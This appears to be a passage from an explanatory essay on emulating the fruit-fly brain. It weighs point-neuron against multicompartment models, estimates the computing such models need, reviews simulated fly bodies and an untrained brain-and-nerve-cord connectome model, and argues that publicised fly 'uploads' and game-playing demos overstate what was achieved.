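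Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, compared the visual responses of 91 fly cell types with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning but poor for receptive field size, the area of the visual scene to which a cell responds. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, they explain that many models assume larger neurons respond to a larger area, which was not the case in the flies. Cell types that shared some connections, such as an input from the same type, did not necessarily respond alike either. Strong inputs had a disproportionate influence, so similarity across many weak connections may be a poor guide to what a cell does.

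### Whether a neuron's shape matters

None of these results tests multicompartment models directly. Compartments are most worthwhile if a synapse's position on the dendrites makes a big difference. Two groups used connectome data to test whether it does.

Hafez, Escribano and colleagues (2023), in *The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration*, modelled an output neuron of the mushroom body with 4,336 dendritic sections. They placed all 12,770 of its synapses from Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's principal neurons, and fitted the membrane properties to recordings from real cells. When they activated synapses one at a time, the local voltage change ranged from about 0.03 to 1 millivolt, but at the cell body the changes differed by less than a thousandth of a millivolt. Distant branches are thinner, so the same current changes their voltage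 more, which almost exactly offsets the signal lost on the way to the cell body. Activating 13 synapses chosen at random had about the same effect as activating a real Kenyon cell's 12 to 14 synapses.

Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman and colleagues (2024), in *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers*, found something similar in two descending neurons that respond to approaching objects. In DNp01, individual synapses changed the local voltage by anywhere from 0.2 to 5 millivolts, but they all changed the voltage where spikes begin by between 0.045 and 0.061 millivolts. In DNp03, the change where spikes begin was between 0.16 and 0.19 millivolts. The combined effect grew in proportion to the number of synapses up to about 100, then more slowly, because open synapses let some of one another's current leak away. Synapses packed closely together had more variable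 effects, but the real ones are spread out enough to avoid most of this.

These results mostly favour point neurons, but they also reveal a weakness in point-neuron models that use the same constants for every neuron. Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues gave every synapse the same conductance, yet a synapse had about three times as much effect on DNp03 as on DNp01, which has unusually thick branches. In Shiu's model, a synapse has the same effect on both. A modeller could correct this by giving each neuron its own constant, without adding compartments.

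However, both studies used passive models, in which the dendrites have no voltage-gated channels. This kept the number of unknowns manageable, because letting five channel densities vary freely in each dendritic section of the mushroom body neuron would have added more than 21,000. But leaving out the channels also removed the mechanism most likely to make location matter.

Vieira and colleagues added the channels back, first modeling a T5 cell that fired normally with sodium channels only in its axon. When they spread the same total sodium conductance evenly over the cell, it stopped firing, and no adjustment of the total restored the original spike pattern.

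They then attached visible tags to the flies' own channels to see where these sit in real T4 and T5 cells, and recorded how the channels open and close in cultured fly cells. The sodium channel, Para, is in the axons. In most variants, the voltages at which half the channels activate and half inactivate are about 20 millivolts apart. In the variant they tested, these voltages are nearly equal, at −41.1 and −42.8 millivolts, so some channels stay open between about −60 and −30 millivolts and pass a small steady current.

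In the simulated T5 cell, this current amplifies inputs that arrive together, as they do when something moves in the cell's preferred direction, but it does not produce repeated spikes. Shifting inactivation by 15 millivolts removed most of the amplification and made the cell less selective for direction. Spreading the channels over the whole cell had a similar but weaker effect. In 1,000 random combinations of channel densities, the cell was never strongly selective when the density of Para was low, while the densities of three of the four potassium channels made little difference.

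This is the best evidence for Collins's view, but it comes from a simulation, and Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that direct proof would require altering the channels in living flies. The T5 cells in Lappalainen's networks have passive membranes and still detect motion in the right direction. If real T5 cells rely on the sodium current, those networks detect motion partly by a different mechanism, which is good enough for predicting responses but not for an emulation.

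### Collins's reply

In his later, undated roadmap, Collins calls Shiu's results highly encouraging but still recommends at least multicompartment Hodgkin-Huxley models with dendritic spikes. He thinks that accurate predictions for two selected circuits do not make leaky integrate-and-fire models sufficient for a whole brain, because many other processes regulate brain activity. He also lists many other factors, including plasticity, neuromodulators, the electric fields around neurons and the movement of RNA between cells.

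He is right that two circuits are not enough. Feeding and grooming were good candidates for a simple model because biologists already knew the inputs and outputs and the path between them is short. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results in circuits with a lot of background inhibition or neuromodulation. Their 91% result doesn't establish that the same model would learn, sleep or choose a mate like a fly.

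But the failures do not clearly support his remedy. More compartments would not have helped with Phantom, which needs neurons that fire in the background, or with Usnea, which probably needs neuropeptides. Even the T5 result depends more on the type of sodium channel than on its exact position. A detailed model with guessed channels may be no more faithful than a simple one, because very different combinations of channels and synapses can produce almost identical activity, as Vieira and colleagues point out. For now, the measurements that Collins's equations need exist for only a few of the fly's thousands of cell types.

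"Almost certainly" was therefore too strong for models meant to predict which neurons drive a behaviour. For an emulation, he is probably right that identical point neurons are not enough, but that does not mean every neuron needs a Hodgkin-Huxley equation in every segment. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details are necessary. It would be sensible to give each cell type its own measured excitability and background activity first, then add compartments where a single point fails. Lappalainen and colleagues already used compartments for CT1, a neuron that spans the whole optic lobe and whose parts act almost independently. They gave it a separate compartment for each column of the visual grid in the two regions it serves, and kept their other neurons as single points.

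## Running the model in a body and judging the result

Once every neuron has its equations, researchers still have to find a computer fast enough to solve them, give the virtual insect a body to control, and judge whether the result counts as an emulation. The computing has turned out to be the easiest part.

### How much computing a fly brain needs

Collins measured computing in floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a fruit fly, he multiplied 135,000 neurons by 1,000 input synapses each and by 10 spikes a second, which gives about 10⁹ synaptic events a second. He then multiplied that by 1.2 million, the number of operations a second that one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs, and got 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. His figure for a honeybee was ten times higher.

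The units in this calculation are inconsistent. The 1.2 million is a rate per neuron, so it should be multiplied by the number of neurons, not the number of synaptic events. The fly would then need about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations a second, and the synaptic events would add less than 1%. This figure assumes one compartment per neuron, but Collins wanted many. His total would cover about 7,400 per neuron. The mushroom body neuron that Hafez and colleagues modelled had 4,336 dendritic sections, so his estimate is more than enough even for cells like that one.

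His two inputs are better supported than the formula. The number of operations per neuron comes from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), a comparison of common neuron models. According to the blog post *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, Izhikevich's figures are 1,200 operations for the Hodgkin-Huxley model and 5 for integrate-and-fire. Those are for one millisecond of simulated time, so 1.2 million operations per simulated second is right for Hodgkin-Huxley. The other input is 1,000 synapses per neuron. FlyWire has about 390 per neuron between mapped neurons, but about 930 counting every synapse the software detected.

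Collins concluded that existing supercomputers were fast enough, and his mistake does not change that conclusion. The fastest machine he cited could do 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than 100 times what he estimated the fly would require. Zanichelli and colleagues now say that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

Point neurons need far less computing power. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran Shiu's model of the FlyWire brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which have many small processors designed to exchange spikes. One simulated second of the sugar experiment took 4.4 seconds in the usual software and 0.054 seconds on the chips. This was an easy case because only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. When the team made every neuron fire five times a second,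 a simulated second took 0.95 seconds on the chips, and at Collins's rate of ten spikes a second it took 1.7 seconds. To fit the connectome into the chips' memory, the team let synapses of equal strength share storage. This works only while the synapses stay fixed, so a simulated fly that learns would need a different way to store them.

Collins had also recommended field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted the male fly's whole central nervous system, 166,700 neurons, onto one such low-cost chip. The chip simulated 0.1 seconds of activity in 0.087 seconds on average while the network received images of handwritten digits. A continuous all-white image slowed this to 0.108 seconds, slightly slower than real time. Ye had to compress each neuron's state to fit the network on the chip, and only about 42% of individual spikes then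 matched the uncompressed version, although average firing rates barely changed.

None of this hardware work used the detailed neuron models Collins wanted. But the missing ion channel measurements are a much bigger obstacle to using those models than the number of operations they require.

### A body for the virtual insect

Collins thought the simulation of the body could be much rougher than that of the brain. He cited a simulated worm that moved like a worm even though its muscles were just springs on a wireframe. He expected sense organs to need more sophisticated models, but noted that fairly simple signal-processing models already predicted how crickets' auditory neurons respond to sound.

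He also cited the Reichardt detector, a formula that detects motion by comparing the brightness at two points after delaying one of the signals. This was a poor example of a sense organ, because the fly detects motion with neurons in its optic lobe, the T4 and T5 cells, so an emulation should get motion detection from its neurons.

Collins thought hormones were among the hardest parts to model. They travel in the hemolymph, the insect's blood, which flows freely around the organs, so a model could probably treat them as evenly mixed. But their effects depend on context, so he proposed laboratory tests of many hormones in combination.

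Two simulated fly bodies now exist, NeuroMechFly and flybody, and both run in the physics engine MuJoCo. Pavan Ramdya's group built NeuroMechFly at EPFL, a Swiss university. EPFL describes a second version with vision, smell and complex terrain. Flybody can walk and fly. An artificial neural network trained to mimic recordings of real flies controls its movements, according to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) acknowledge in *The embodied brain* that simulated bodies often consist of rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs.

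Whether that roughness matters depends on the behaviour. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the female BANC connectome and the male one in simulated bodies, replacing the leg muscles with several kinds of motor and artificial muscle. A reflex that resists a push on a leg joint persisted in 39 of 40 settings, but walking speed ranged from under 5 to 14 millimetres a second depending on the actuator. Collins's shortcut therefore seems safe for the reflex but not for the gait.

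The sensory part of the model was more fragile. Muñoz Arias had to guess the maximum firing rate of the neurons that sense joint position, and chose 200 spikes a second. At 100, the reflex did not appear. The study lists about 150 such assumptions. It also leaves out neuromodulation, so nobody has yet tried Collins's plan for hormones in these models.

### An untrained connectome in a body

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) is the fullest attempt so far at something like a virtual insect. The team turned BANC into a network of 172,433 point neurons, including about 6,400 glia and other non-neuronal cells that rarely fire. They kept every constant from Shiu's brain model and did not train the network.

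The team first tested 15 pathways without a body, choosing ones whose role in the animal was already known. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose most of that effect in a rewired control, and meet a behavioural criterion the team had written down beforehand. Seven passed outright. For example, sugar activated the proboscis motor neuron MN9, bitter taste suppressed that response, and neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers the escape jump. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses.

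Some of these passes are weak. When the sugar neurons were driven at 200 spikes a second, MN9 fired 1.9 times a second, whereas Muñoz Arias gives 93 times a second for the original FlyWire model. Two other weak passes involve the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3. The model passed these tests if the leg motor neurons were more active on the stimulated side, but in the simulated body that activity turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns toward it.

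The reason is that the network has no background activity. In a walking fly, DNa02 turns the animal by shortening the strides on its own side, but in a silent network it has no activity to reduce. When the team gave every neuron random input at 2 spikes a second, DNa02 did reduce the leg drive on its own side, though by slightly less than the threshold they had set. The same input weakened the sugar response so much that it no longer passed.

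In another failure, the giant fibre did not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because the connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between them and omits the gap junction that also joins them electrically in the fly. The motor neuron began to respond when the team manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

The model's sense of smell had a more serious fault. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68%, and mostly the same cells. Once activity had started, 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing without any odour. Most of the problem came from 105 excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing. Real cells of this kind excite their targets largely through gap junctions, but the model had no gap junctions and included all these neurons' chemical synapses at full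 strength. Reducing those synapses to 15% of their strength lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 6.1%.

Two mislabelled neurons added to the problem. The APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, normally inhibit Kenyon cells, but the transmitter software had labelled them as excitatory. Correcting the labels lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%. A few per cent of wrong labels can therefore matter a great deal if they include cells like these two, which together make some 23,000 synapses onto the Kenyon cells.

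Minnick and colleagues then put the network into NeuroMechFly. Every 50 milliseconds, the odour and any approaching objects set the firing rates of sensory neurons, and the leg motor neurons set how large a step each leg took. NeuroMechFly's own controller set the stepping rhythm. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas with walls and 32 odour sources. They reached an average of 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for flies with rewired brains and 7% for a random walk. When the team disconnected a successful fly's senses and replayed its leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, it reached only 2% of the sources.

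The fly's turning came from a formula, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that its wiring can navigate. The formula compared the odour on the left and right and slowed the legs on the stronger side. The network only scaled the turn by one number, the balance between the mushroom body output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. When Minnick and colleagues fixed this number by hand in a separate test, flies without a mushroom body found all three sources, and flies with rewired brains found 2.55 on average.

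Muñoz Arias rebuilt the whole system and confirmed the problem. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources, fewer than the original's 30.25 but far more than one with a shuffled network. With the odour formula switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed, the real network reached 23.5 sources and the shuffled one 22.9. The measured wiring therefore determined whether the fly approached odours, but not how it reached them.

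The model could also learn to avoid an odour. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens synapses from Kenyon cells onto certain output neurons during a simulated punishment, and after training none of 20 flies reached the source. Punishment without the odour had the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were firing anyway. The exception was the version with the corrected odour response, in which the flies had to experience the odour and the punishment together.

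### Why lifelike movement is not enough

Collins wanted to compare virtual insects with living ones and refine the model until they behaved alike. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) show in *The digital sphinx* that this test can fail badly. They gave a simulated fly body the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. Random connections carried signals about the fly's posture to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies.

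The result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and the worm's wiring never changed during training, so nearly all the skill must have come from the artificial network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's. Reviewers at the journal eLife asked them to run that control, and one suggested that the worm's natural rhythms might have helped. Either way, the walking is not evidence of how a fly's brain works.

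Collins also required measured wiring and realistic neurons from the right animal, which rules out a worm. But a model can meet these requirements and still get its behaviour from whatever connects the brain to the body. Comparing its behaviour with a real fly's will not reveal this.

Rewired controls help, but they aren't conclusive either. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FlyWire's connections to walk and fly in flybody. On the hardest turns its angle error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired version that had the same training. The fly's wiring is evidently a good starting point for learning to move. But training also set the properties of each neuron and built the links to the senses and legs, so the network may move the body quite differently from a fly.

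Without such training, coordinated movement has not appeared. In Muñoz Arias's experiments, both connectomes produced reflexes, and the leg circuits could generate rhythms when the neurons followed a simpler model based on firing rates. But neither connectome could make the body walk on six legs or keep it stable in flight. Those behaviours required engineered controllers, which could receive commands such as "turn left" from the connectome.

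### The "upload" and the video games

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a simulated fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, attributed several behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

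Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step, and credits the published connectome and brain models that the team used. The team combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly. Because the FlyWire connectome stops at the neck, they needed a separate way to turn the brain model's output into leg movements.

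A hobbyist who rebuilt part of the system for the blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* found that the fly walked because the program directly stimulated P9, a neuron that commands forward walking, and NeuroMechFly then produced the steps. The hobbyist had at first thought that the fly was choosing to walk toward sugar. An eLife reviewer complained that Eon had released no paper or code with its claim. On this evidence, "upload" was the wrong word. The demonstration joined a brain model to a body, but a person had chosen which neurons would control the body and how.

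The male connectome set off a second wave in September 2026, when people posted videos of fly brains playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the projects did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly admitted that the fly had learned one track and made little use of what it saw. Others had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, and that network could probably have played without the connectome, much like the digital sphinx. Mineault welcomed the public interest but concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

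### What would count as an emulation

A better test has to look inside the model. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to reproduce the original's internal causes, and they call a model with just enough biological detail to qualify a "minimal brain emulation". A model can meet this minimum and still make poor predictions, so they treat faithfulness as a separate measurement. They also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Minnick's model meets that threshold, because the neurons behind the eye that are missing from BANC amount to about 7% of FlyWire's total.

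They grade biological detail on seven scales. The table compares Minnick's model with the most demanding level of each.

| Scale | Minnick and colleagues' model | Most demanding level |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Measured wiring, but many synapses unassigned and no gap junctions | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | Nearly all of the brain and nerve cord | Roughly the whole body |
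| Cell types | Excitatory or inhibitory, otherwise identical | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | One class of synapse, in the learning tests only | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuron model | Single points | Compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None, apart from an imposed punishment signal | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | 0.1 milliseconds | Microseconds or faster |

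The model scores well on wiring and coverage and badly on cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation. But these scales measure what a modeller has put into the model, and Collins's critics would reasonably ask whether all of it is necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want tests of the running model, including its neural activity, its behaviour in a body and its response to controlled interventions.

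Minnick's model gives mixed results on these. Its neural activity is wrong in the mushroom body, where about ten times as many cells respond to odours as should. Its behaviour in the arenas looks excellent but should count for less, because a shuffled brain does nearly as well once someone adjusts a single number. Its response to interventions is the most encouraging result. Seven of 15 pathways pass, although the two steering pathways turn the body the wrong way.

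The model therefore simulates some of the fly's circuits using the right mechanisms, but it does not yet emulate the fly. Its great advantage over the demonstrations is that its failures are informative. Minnick and colleagues suggest adding the missing features one at a time, such as gap junctions or realistic background activity, and scoring each new version on the same tests. That would show which of the details Collins asked for make the model more like a fly.
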